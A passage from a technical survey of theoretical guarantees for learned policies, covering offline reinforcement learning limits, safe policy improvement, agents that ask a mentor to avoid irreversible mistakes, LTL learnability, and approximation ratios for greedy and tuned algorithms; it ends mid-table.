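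The guarantee usually does not hold for neural networks. The step-by-step method needs a valid margin at every state and action, and statisticians can compute these margins for linear models but not, in general, for deep networks. A common substitute treats the network's last layer as a linear model, but Jiang and Xie note that no proof supports this. The version for large problems requires a nested search that is hard to do with networks.

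### When a good fit to the values is not enough

Jiang and Xie's guarantee also needs an assumption about the value functions that the algorithm can represent. Assuming that they include the true one isn't enough.

In an example with two states, one action and no rewards, the first state leads to the second, which leads back to itself, so both values are 0. The algorithm can only represent values of the form w for the first state and 2w for the second, which includes the true values at w = 0. Fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, computes a target for each state from the current estimate, fits the closest w, and repeats. With γ = 0.9, both targets are 1.8w, but the algorithm can't represent equal values for the two states unless both are 0. If the records are split evenly between the states, the best fit multiplies w by 1.08 each round. An initial w of 0.01 therefore grows to 22 after 100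 rounds, even with unlimited data and κ = 1.8 for runs that start in the first state.

The usual remedy is to assume Bellman completeness, meaning that applying one such update to any function in the family gives another function in the family. Enlarging the family can destroy this property, as happens when the family containing only w = 0 is expanded to the one above. In ordinary prediction, a larger family never worsens the best available fit, but here it may make the method diverge.

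Solving for w directly gives the right answer in this example, so the failure is due to the algorithm. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2021) proved that there are other problems where every algorithm needs a number of samples exponential in the length of the task to evaluate a policy from offline data. This holds even if the value of every policy is exactly linear in known features and the data cover all directions of the feature space well. Their notion of coverage differs from κ, but Jiang and Xie report that Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed that a bounded κ and a family containing the true value function are also insufficient.

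Past data can fail to identify the best action even when a linear function of the features fits every reward closely. Suppose there are a million actions, one of which earns 1 while the rest earn nothing. With 6,000 features, each action can have a vector of length 1 such that no two vectors have an inner product larger than 0.1 in absolute value. A linear function that uses the good action's vector as its weights predicts 1 for that action and at most 0.1, in absolute value, for all others, so it fits every reward to within 0.1. But if the data omit the good action, every recorded reward is zero, and nothing distinguishes the good action from the other untried ones, even if the data cover every direction of the feature space. The data must contain half a million different actions to include the good one with probability one half.

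Du, Kakade and colleagues (2020) used constructions of this kind to show that tasks with many steps can require exponentially many samples when the misfit is above a threshold that depends on the number of features. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) proved an exponential lower bound for problems with no misfit, where the optimal values are exactly linear. The learner in these problems can query a simulator, so the difficulty is not confined to fixed data. Their construction uses a very large number of actions.

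Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) showed how errors in fitting the rewards can limit a learner that chooses which actions to test. If d features fit the rewards to within ε, the learner can test a small, well-spread set of actions and find one within order ε√d of the best. Doing substantially better can require testing nearly every action. For 6,000 features, √d is about 77, so with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 gives no useful guarantee, while an error of 0.001 limits the loss to about 0.08, up to a constant factor. A learner with fixed data cannot choose which actions are tested and may do worse.

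These lower bounds describe the hardest problems that satisfy the stated assumptions, and additional structure can rule such problems out. For example, Bellman completeness holds if the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Whole recorded runs may also help, because they show total rewards over several steps. *A Tutorial* (2025) reports that it is still unknown whether such runs suffice when only the comparator has coverage and the family contains the value function of every policy, though its author suspects they do.

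The same difficulty affects testing. Jiang and Xie point out that the standard methods cannot identify the correct one of two candidate value functions, even when one is exactly right. One solution groups state-action pairs together when each candidate gives them nearly the same value. If values run from 0 to 10 and the grouping uses steps of 0.1, there are at most about 10,000 groups, however many states exist. The drawback is a more complicated coverage condition, which concerns the simplified problem that the grouping creates.

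### Not doing worse than the current policy

An organisation with a working policy may accept the weaker guarantee that a replacement will not be worse. The data usually cover the current policy well because that policy produced them. If the data match its occupancy exactly, its κ is 1.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) proposed high-confidence policy improvement, which uses a statistical test to decide whether to replace the current policy. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to compute a 1 − δ lower confidence bound on the candidate's value. It returns the candidate only if this bound exceeds a required level, such as the current policy's value. If the confidence bound is valid, the chance of returning a policy whose value is below that level is at most δ.

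The test requires an estimate of the candidate's value from runs of the current policy. Importance sampling does this by multiplying each run's return by the ratio of the run's probability under the candidate to its probability under the current policy. This requires no model of the environment and no assumption about value functions, but the ratio is a product of per-step ratios, so it can become very large. If the current policy chooses at random between two actions for ten steps and the candidate always makes the same choices, on average only one run in 1,024 matches the candidate, and its weight is 1,024. In 1,000 runs, there is a 38% chance that none matches. If the current policy takes the candidate's action 90% of the time, the largest weight is only 2.9. Small changes to the policy can therefore pass the test much more easily than large ones.

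Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) developed baseline bootstrapping, which applies caution separately at each state and action. If the records contain fewer examples of an action in a given state than a chosen threshold, the new policy keeps the current policy's probability for that action. It optimises an estimated model everywhere else. For example, if ten of 1,000 records of a working machine show it running fast, a threshold of 50 would leave the rate of fast running at 1%. With high probability, the new policy's value is below the current policy's by at most a margin that shrinks as the threshold rises. However, a higher threshold also leaves less room for improvement.

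Pessimism gives a similar guarantee if it is applied to the difference in value between a policy and the current one. Jiang and Xie describe a method by Bhardwaj and colleagues that scores a policy by the smallest value of J(policy) − J(current) over all environment models consistent with the data. The current policy scores 0, so the best score is at least 0. If the true environment is among the models, the chosen policy is at least as good as the current one. An algorithm that maximises only the worst-case value has no such guarantee, because the model that is worst for one policy need not be worst for the other.

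### Probably approximately aligned policies

Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask for near-optimality from every state. They consider an agent that makes social decisions, such as setting tax rates. The reward at each step is an average of the utilities that people assign to the resulting state of society. This may be the ordinary mean or another power mean, which can give more weight to the worst off. Write W for the expected discounted total of these rewards. A policy is "probably approximately aligned" with tolerances δ and ε if, from any given state,

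W(policy) ≥ W(best policy) − ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. In this definition, alignment means near-optimality on a stated objective. It assumes that preferences and the population stay constant and that the utilities people report are the right thing to maximise.

The agent plans with a world model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a suitable policy exists if, at every state and action, the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the model's is below

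ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²),

where ΔW is the range of possible values of W. The policy samples possible futures from the model, asks a random group of people to rate them and takes the action with the best estimated total. The proof excludes a reward equal to the utility of the worst-off person, because a random group may leave that person out.

The last column shows how strict the condition is when ε is a tenth of the range and an event has a true probability of one half. It gives the number of observations at which the standard error of the observed frequency equals the permitted error.

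| Discount factor γ | Largest KL divergence | Permitted error in the probability | Observations for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.006 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000001 | 0.00025 | 4 million |
| 0.99 | 0.00000000001 | 0.0000025 | 40 billion |

No government could observe the result of one tax rate in one state of society 40 billion times. The condition also covers every state and action, including those that no sensible policy would reach, whereas pessimistic learning needs good data only for the states and actions that the comparator policy reaches. If the model gives probability zero to any possible outcome, the KL divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

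Part of this strictness comes from the proof. For any fixed policy, using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones changes W by at most ΔW/(1 − γ) times the largest total variation between them. A policy that is optimal in the model therefore loses at most twice that amount in reality. KL divergence is at least twice the square of total variation, so a divergence of ε²(1 − γ)²/(2ΔW²) is enough if planning is nearly exact. For γ = 0.99, this requirement is 40,000 times less strict and lowers the 40 billion observations to a million, which is still too many to collect for tax policy.

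Computation is another obstacle. With γ = 0.9 and the same ε, the theorem requires the planner to look at least 64 steps ahead. Even with two actions and one sampled outcome for each, it would have to simulate more than 10^19 paths.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer regard their condition as hard to meet and offer a weaker guarantee, which applies to any existing policy. They call an action safe if, on average over its outcomes, the best possible policy could still achieve a total of at least ω afterwards. Their safeguard estimates the value of each action with the world model and permits only those whose estimate is at least

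γω + U_max + α,

where U_max is the largest reward for one step and α allows for errors in the model and the sampling. An action that passes must lead to good prospects, because its immediate reward can account for at most U_max of its value. The safeguard then rescales the original policy's probabilities over the permitted actions. If none passes, the agent stops.

The allowance α grows with the model's error, so a poor model makes the agent stop more often. For γ = 0.99, if α has to allow for a KL divergence above about 0.00005, it becomes so large that no action can pass for any ω above the worst possible total. A KL divergence of that size corresponds to an error of half a percentage point on an event with probability one half. The safeguard can therefore work with a much less accurate model than the near-optimality theorem requires, but the model must still be very accurate.

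The guarantee covers only what the best policy could achieve from the next state, so an agent that keeps good options open but never uses them still satisfies it. Because the guarantee averages over outcomes, it may permit an action with a small chance of disaster. The probability δ applies to each decision, so with δ = 0.01, the guarantee still allows an unsafe action to be almost certain over 100 decisions. Stopping is harmless only if society does well without the decisions the agent was supposed to make.

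## When trial and error cannot guarantee a good policy

A learner that acts for itself can try any action, unlike one limited to past records, but experience still cannot guarantee that it finds a good policy when a mistake is permanent or when the objective covers an unlimited future.

### Irreversible mistakes

Suppose a learner faces two doors, each leading to a room with no exit. Every step earns a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The good door is on the left in world A and on the right in world B, and the learner has no way to tell which world it is in before it goes through a door.

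The learner must therefore choose the left door with the same probability q in both worlds. Over the T steps after the choice, its expected loss against the best policy is (1 − q)T in world A and qT in world B. The two losses add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected loss of T/2 in each world, and any other value of q gives a larger loss in one of them.

The learner finds out which world it is in after one step through a door, but by then the information is useless. A longer run does not help either, because the loss per step stays at one half for any T.

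Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state a "trap" if it forces a loss proportional to the length of the run. Most proven regret bounds exclude traps by assumption. Some assume that the learner can always recover from an error. Others divide time into episodes and return the learner to the start after each one, so choosing the wrong door ruins at most one episode. A third group compares the learner with the best policy from the state it has already reached. By that measure, a learner in the bad room has no regret, since all actions there are equally worthless. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret over a broad enough class of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random.

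### Asking an overseer

At each step in Kosoy's setting, the learner either acts or delegates to an advisor and observes the advisor's action and the new state. The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability above some ε. Such an advisor is safe but may perform poorly, so delegating every step is not a solution.

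The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and adopts a policy that is optimal under it.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe. If not, the algorithm delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after each observation and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold η.

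The algorithm delegates only when it is unsure what the advisor might do, so each delegation provides some minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is ln N, which limits the expected number of delegations to the order of ln N/(ηε) when ε is small.

With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ)]^(1/4).

A is the number of actions, τ measures the loss from nonfatal errors, and C is an unspecified constant. The number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls tenfold and the number of delegations rises only tenfold. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the regret bound drops below 1 only when the effective horizon exceeds 28 million steps. The theorem also requires finitely many states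 and actions, and the algorithm's settings depend on the discount factor.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not use the list of hypotheses. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. The goal is to make both the total regret and the fraction of rounds in which the learner asks for help approach 0 as T grows.

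The learner needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": if μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a on input x, and m(x) is the mentor's action, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

The assumption is that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe on a similar input as the mentor's own choice there. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the inputs are described in a way that places the two spots far apart. Without any such assumption, a single departure from the mentor could make catastrophe certain.

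Local generalization alone does not guarantee a good policy. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action. The wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and most dangerous in the middle.

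For example, with a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is roughly 0.001%.

The positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, which limits the number of mistakes. It also asks for help whenever the current input is far from every earlier input on which the mentor took the proposed action, which limits the cost of each mistake. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is T^(−1/(2n+1))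 and the number of queries is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million rounds, this gives:

| Numbers describing an input (n) | Regret | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

With n = 10, reducing the regret to 0.01 would take 10^42 rounds. An image or a page of text takes far more than ten numbers to represent, so for such inputs the theorem shows what is possible in principle but gives no usable figure.

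As in imitation, the learner never sees a payoff. The bound therefore holds for every payoff function that satisfies the assumption, and an error in a written objective cannot mislead the learner. The learner's safety depends on the mentor, because the guarantee allows the learner's chance of catastrophe to be as high as the mentor's plus the regret.

Avoiding catastrophe does not by itself earn any reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes with infinitely many states, no resets and irreversible actions. The paper calls the two-door problem "Heaven or Hell" and measures regret by comparing the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned on its own path. If the learner enters the bad room when the mentor would have entered the good one, regret therefore grows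 by 1 at every later step.

The proof shows that the lost reward is at most T + 1 times the learner's excess risk summed over all rounds. This sum shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)), so total regret grows more slowly than T and the loss per step approaches 0. The number of queries grows at a similar rate to regret. Both grow almost as fast as T when n is large, as the paper acknowledges. The algorithm also needs exact distances between states, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one.

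Kosoy's learner can end up better than its advisor, whereas this learner is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance. In both settings, the overseer supplies the knowledge that the learner cannot safely gather. If the overseer doesn't know which door is good either, the loss of T/2 remains.

### Objectives with no deadline

Resets would solve the two-door problem, but they don't help with some objectives that cover an unlimited future. Suppose a robot has to stay on a platform forever, and at each step it falls off with probability p, which is either 0 or one in a billion. The probability that it is still there after t steps is (1 − p)^t. If p is 0, this is always 1. If p is one in a billion, this drops to 37% after a billion steps and approaches 0 in the limit. So a change of one billionth in p changes the objective, the probability of staying on forever, from 1 to 0.

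No fixed number of test steps can settle which case holds, because some positive p will always be too small to detect reliably. If p is one in a billion, a million steps will show no fall with probability 99.9%, and the data will then look the same as if p were 0. Whatever rule the tester uses, its error probabilities in the two cases must add up to at least 0.999. Three billion steps would show a fall with probability 95%, but if p were one in a trillion, they would probably show none.

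Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved a general version of this result in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing runs with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". For example, "always upright" describes balancing a pole, and "eventually at the goal" describes reaching a destination. The value of a policy is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

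The proof uses two worlds. In one, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p at each step, action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The other world swaps the two actions. In either world, always taking the correct action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. For any policy, the chances of success in the two worlds add up to 1, so no policy can be within, say, 0.1 of the optimum in both.

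If N samples show only the agent staying in place, they contain no information about which world it is in. In at least one world, the learner then fails to find a near-optimal policy with probability at least one half. Such data occur with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so keeping the overall chance of failure below δ requires

½ · (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 230 samples for p = 0.01 and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. It applies even to a learner whose simulator can sample any action in any state, so better exploration cannot remove it.

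The theorem concerns learning in which the number of samples depends only on the numbers of states and actions, the tolerance and δ, and grows at most polynomially. Such learning is possible for an LTL formula if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always clear whether a run satisfies the formula. "Upright for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always upright" and "eventually at the goal" do not. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that such learning is impossible for safety objectives (never enter a bad state) and reachability objectives (eventually enter a good one).

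In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the number of samples that existing algorithms for LTL objectives needed rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. The algorithms learned good policies given enough data, which is consistent with the theorem, because p is fixed in any one environment and a long enough run will reveal it. But the learner cannot tell when it has seen enough. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) therefore aims for asymptotic optimality, which guarantees a good policy in the limit of unlimited experience but puts no bound on how much experience is needed to reach one.

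The same difficulty arises when checking a finished policy. One way to prove that a policy reaches its target with probability 1 is to assign each state a number so that, on average, the number falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the policy reaches the target. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) proves that no algorithm can learn a correct assignment from a number of samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the required confidence.

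### What the repairs change

Setting a deadline makes the objective learnable. If the robot only has to stay on the platform for a million steps, a one-in-a-billion chance of falling at each step gives it only a 0.1% chance of falling before the deadline. This objective is often closer to what people want, since no robot runs forever. But a policy that is certain to fall one step after the deadline gets a perfect score, and testing a policy can still take a long time. Suppose a 1% chance of falling within the million steps is slightly too high. That corresponds to a per-step probability of about one in 100 million, and detecting it with 95% probability takes 300 million steps, or 300 times the robot's working life.

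Discounting is another way to make the objective learnable. If the robot earns 1 for each step on the platform and γ = 0.99, its value is 100 when p is 0 and about 99.99999 when p is one in a billion. The value no longer jumps at p = 0, but a robot that stays on the platform for ever now has almost the same value as one that is certain to fall eventually.

Discounting can also reverse a choice, as it did for the machine that can run slowly or fast. Suppose one route always reaches the goal after 100 steps, while another reaches it at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise never does. Under the objective "eventually at the goal", the slow route is better, with a value of 1 against 0.6. If success after t steps counts as γ^t, the slow route is worth only 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so the risky route is better. The slow route is better again only when γ exceeds about 0.995. Yang and colleagues note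 that some discounted versions of LTL have a critical setting that produces the optimal policy for the original formula, but this setting depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no robust sampling-based method can translate safety or reachability objectives into discounted rewards.

Assuming a known minimum transition probability leaves the objective unchanged but restricts the guarantee to environments that satisfy the minimum. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, the chance that a given one never appears in 299 tries of an action is below 5%. The learner can then treat a transition it has not seen in those tries as impossible, using a correspondingly smaller δ for each transition when there are many to rule out. If the assumed minimum is too high, though, the learner can miss a transition that matters. One with probability 0.001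 would go unseen in 299 tries 74% of the time, and the learner might conclude that a policy is safe forever when it is certain to fail eventually. Such a minimum is hardest to justify for rare faults.

Other work looks for different facts about the environment that would make a guarantee possible. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows that one additional parameter suffices for LTL and a larger class of objectives. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a reachability algorithm that needs only limited information and doesn't build a model of the environment. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) studies two players with opposed goals and requires them to cooperate while learning. Otherwise, an opponent who can end every practice game on the first move could keep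 the learner from seeing the rest of the game.

Another option is to keep the objective and the full range of environments but accept a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger that runs for a set time, then returns a policy and a bound on its suboptimality. The bound is valid however much the algorithm has learned, but it may be 1, which every policy satisfies.

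## Objectives for which greedy or tuned policies have a known ratio

For some objectives, a simple rule has a proven approximation ratio without any training. A learned policy then only needs to copy the rule closely, or tune it without losing the ratio.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose a building has 12 rooms in a row and can have at most two sensors. A sensor at location A covers rooms 1 to 6, one at B covers rooms 7 to 12, and one at C covers rooms 3 to 10. A sensor at A covers six new rooms if it is placed first, but only two if there is already a sensor at C.

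An objective f has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if an item e never adds more to a large set T than to a smaller set S contained in it:

f(S + e) − f(S) ≥ f(T + e) − f(T).

The greedy rule repeatedly adds the item with the largest gain. Here it picks C, which covers eight rooms, and then A or B, which adds two more, for a total of 10. The best pair, A and B, covers all 12, so the ratio is 12/10, or 1.2.

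Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection always achieves a fixed ratio if f is submodular, the empty set has value 0 and adding an item never lowers the value. Suppose the budget allows k items, and let G be the value of the items picked so far. Adding all k items of the best set would bring the value to at least the optimum, so together they gain at least optimum − G. By diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least as much, so one of them gains at least (optimum − G)/k. The greedy pick gains no less, which means that each pick shrinks the shortfall by a factor of at least 1 − 1/k. After k picks, the shortfall is at most

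(1 − 1/k)^k ≤ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of the optimum. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the optimum, a ratio of 1.58. For two sensors the bound is 75%, or nine of the 12 rooms. As Golovin and Krause (2010) note in *Adaptive Submodularity*, Feige showed in 1998 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant for all such problems unless P = NP.

A larger budget improves the guarantee. With three times as many picks as the comparator, greedy selection achieves at least 95% of the comparator's value. One can also compute a bound for a specific problem, because the optimum cannot exceed the current value plus the k largest remaining gains. After C and A, a sensor at B would add two rooms and a sensor anywhere else would add none, so the optimum is at most 12. This proves a ratio of 1.2 without a search for the best pair.

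### Policies that act and observe in turn

Now suppose each sensor fails with probability 1/4, and the installer sees whether one works before placing the next. The solution is then a policy instead of a fixed set. The best policy starts with A, then chooses B if A works and C if A fails. It covers 9.375 rooms on average, compared with 9 for always choosing A and B. The greedy policy picks the location with the largest expected gain given the outcomes so far, so it starts with C and covers 8.25 rooms on average, 88% of the best policy's average.

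Golovin and Krause call an objective adaptive submodular if the expected gain of an item never increases as the policy picks more items and observes their states. They proved that if expected gains are also never negative, the greedy policy achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the expected value of the best adaptive policy. Both conditions hold for sensor coverage with independent failures and for some marketing problems, in which a company gives a product to one person, sees whom that person influences and then chooses the next recipient.

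The theorem assumes a known probability distribution over the items' states, and an objective can be adaptive submodular for one distribution but not for another. The theorem also assumes that picking an item reveals its state without changing the state of anything else. This excludes most Markov decision processes, where actions change what happens later.

The greedy policy can fail badly when items are useful only in combination. Suppose a treasure is in one of 1,024 boxes, ten sealed notes each give one binary digit of its position, and the policy may open 11 boxes or notes in total. A note has no immediate value, so the greedy policy opens boxes and finds the treasure about 1% of the time. A policy that opens the notes first finds it every time. Golovin and Krause constructed harder versions in which, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a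 ratio much better than the number of items.

Changing the objective can give a greedy policy a known ratio. If a treasure hunt is scored by the share of possible positions ruled out, each note halves the positions that remain, so the greedy policy reads the notes first. But the ratio then applies to this proxy score, not to finding the treasure.

### When a learned model picks an approximately best item

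A learned model may estimate the gains imperfectly. Suppose that at every step it picks an item whose expected gain is at least 1/α of the largest available. Each pick then shrinks the shortfall by a factor of at least 1 − 1/(αk), so after k picks the policy achieves at least

1 − e^(−1/α)

of the optimum. For α = 2, this is 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%, a ratio of 2.54. Picks that are half as good at every step therefore lower the guarantee from 63% to 39%, and doubling the number of picks restores it to 63% of the best value achievable with the original budget.

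| α | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 1.22 | 56% | 1.79 |
| 2 | 39% | 2.54 |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5 |

The second row applies if every estimated gain is between 0.9 and 1.1 times the true gain, because 1.1/0.9 ≈ 1.22. By the same reasoning, if an inaccurate probability distribution gives every combination of item states between c and d times its true probability, α is at most d/c.

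Requiring a factor α at every step is strict for a neural network, since a single pick with no gain violates it if a gain was possible. Golovin and Krause also give an additive version. If each of k picks falls short of the largest possible gain by at most ε, the policy achieves at least (1 − 1/e) times the optimum, minus kε. With ten picks and ε = 0.01, on a scale where the value cannot exceed 1, the extra loss is at most 0.1. This bound on the extra loss grows in proportion to the number of picks because ε measures errors on the sets the policy itself has built. In plain imitation, the loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

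### Learning to imitate the greedy rule

Designers can often measure the gains only during training. For example, a robot arm may have 30 candidate starting paths but time to try only a few. In training, the designers can check which paths avoid collisions, but in use the robot has only features of each path, such as its distance from obstacles. A list of paths to try has value 1 if any path on it works and 0 otherwise, so a second path that fails in the same situations as the first adds nothing.

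Ross, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Policies for Contextual Submodular Prediction*, trained one policy to fill every position in such a list. Their method is related to DAgger, which trains an imitator on the situations its own actions lead to.

1. The current policy builds a list of k items for a training case.
2. At each position, the algorithm computes how much each possible item would have gained, given the items already on the list. An item's cost is the largest gain minus its own.
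3. The algorithm gives earlier positions less weight, because later picks can partly make up for an early mistake.
4. An online learning method updates the policy to lower its weighted cost.

If values lie between 0 and 1, T is the number of training cases and the online method is deterministic with total regret Reg, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of learned policy ≥ (1 − 1/e) · value of comparator − Reg/T − 2√(2 ln(1/δ)/T).

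For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.05. The guarantee compares the learned policy with the best list of k policies from a chosen class, each of which uses only the features of the case. If every such list performs poorly, the guarantee is weak. The learned policy is a mixture that picks one of the T policies from training at random and uses it for the whole list.

Earlier methods trained a separate predictor for each position. A single predictor can be enough, because even random draws from a good fixed distribution achieve the greedy ratio on average. In the building, drawing twice from A and B selects both locations half the time and the same location twice the other half. The average is nine rooms, which is the 75% of the optimum that greedy selection guarantees for two sensors.

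Achieving low regret on the true costs is generally intractable for infinite policy classes, so Ross and colleagues trained on a convex substitute, such as squared error in predicting the costs. This adds a penalty to the guarantee for the mismatch between the two losses. The penalty is zero if the class contains a perfect predictor, but otherwise the theorem does not bound it.

In one experiment, the policy learned to choose sentences for news summaries and was scored on how much of the wording of human summaries it recovered. It scored 39.2, against 39.0 for separate predictors at each position. A greedy algorithm that could see the human summaries scored 45.2. The task limited summaries by bytes instead of number of sentences, a case that the theorem doesn't cover.

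### Tuning an algorithm without losing its ratio

Another approach is to keep a known algorithm and learn only its settings. In the knapsack problem, each item has a value v and a size s, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set that fits. A greedy rule can rank items by v/s^ρ and pack each one that still fits. Setting ρ = 0 ranks items by value, and setting ρ = 1 ranks them by value per unit of size.

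Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are four items:

| Item | Size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 2 |
| Medium (two of these) | 5 | 9 |
| Large | 10 | 10 |

With ρ = 0, the rule packs the large item, for a value of 10. With ρ = 1, it packs the small item and one medium item, for 11. With ρ = 0.5, it packs both medium items for 18, the optimum.

No single value of ρ guarantees a constant ratio, but running both ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and keeping the better result guarantees a ratio of 2. After any items larger than the knapsack are removed, the rule with ρ = 1 packs by value per unit of size until an item doesn't fit. The packed items and that item together are worth at least the optimum, so either the packed items or that item alone is worth at least half of it. The rule with ρ = 0 packs the most valuable item first, so its result is worth at least as much as the item that didn't fit.

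Adding a third run with a tuned ρ and keeping the best of the three results cannot make the ratio worse. Every algorithm in this family has a ratio of 2, whatever value of ρ training selects. The training data affect only how well the algorithm does on typical problems.

Gupta and Roughgarden (2015), in *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection*, showed how much data the tuning needs. Assume that training and future problems come independently from the same unknown distribution. If H is the largest possible value and d measures the complexity of the family, then

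m = c · (H/ε)² · (d + ln(1/δ))

training problems are enough, where c is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the setting with the best average on these problems has an expected value within 2ε of the best setting in the family.

The complexity d, called the pseudo-dimension, is the largest number of problems on which the family can produce every pattern of high and low results. It is small for the knapsack rule. Two items swap places in the ranking at no more than one value of ρ, so a problem with n items has fewer than n² values at which the result can change. In the example, the result changes only near ρ = 0.15 and ρ = 0.93. For m problems, these values divide the range of ρ into at most n²m intervals, and all settings in one interval give the same results. Producing all 2^m patterns takes at least 2^m intervals, so it is possible only if 2^m is at most n²m. This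 limits d to 24 for 1,000 items and to 45 for a million. The two fixed runs add no change points, so the limits also apply to the family with a ratio of 2.

With 1,000 items, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05H, the bound is about 10,800c training problems. Finding the best setting is also practical because the tuner only has to try one ρ from each interval.

If future problems come from a different distribution, the guarantee on average performance no longer applies, but the worst-case ratio of 2 still does. The ratio alone may be of little practical use, though. Balcan (2020), in *Data-driven Algorithm Design*, notes that worst-case guarantees are weak for many problems and that different methods work best in different applications. When the US communications regulator bought back broadcasting licences in 2016, its auction used a greedy rule that favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered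 with many others. The designers chose the exact formula by experimenting on synthetic cases, and Gupta and Roughgarden present their theorem as an after-the-fact justification for testing simple families of rules this way.

Because the result can change suddenly as ρ varies, tuning is difficult when problems arrive one at a time and the tuner must choose ρ before seeing each one. Gupta and Roughgarden showed that for natural families of algorithms, no tuner can keep its average regret near zero on every sequence of problems, but a tuner can do so if the problems contain enough random variation.

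*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2019) extended the sample bounds to any algorithm whose parameter space splits into regions where performance is a simple function of the parameters. *Algorithm Configuration for Structured Pfaffian Settings* (2024) lists later applications, including clustering, integer programming, decision trees and pricing.

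Tuning can also select among algorithms with different worst-case guarantees. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) studies a learner whose options give larger rewards the more often it picks them. The thesis presents a range of algorithms, each with an optimal guarantee under a different assumption about how rewards grow. Training problems determine which algorithm to use. The chosen algorithm's strong worst-case guarantee applies to a new problem only if that problem satisfies the matching assumption.

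### Graph networks built on known algorithms

A graph neural network assigns a list of numbers to each point in a network and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring points. *Approximation Ratios of Graph Neural Networks for Combinatorial Problems* (Sato, Yamada and Kashima, 2019) gives the best ratios such networks can achieve when the number of updates is fixed, no point has more than D neighbours, and each point's list starts with only its number of neighbours.

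The limits come from symmetry. In a ring of 12 points, every point has two neighbours and can receive the same information, so the network must give all of them the same answer.

| Problem | Optimum on the ring | Network's best answer | Best ratio in general |
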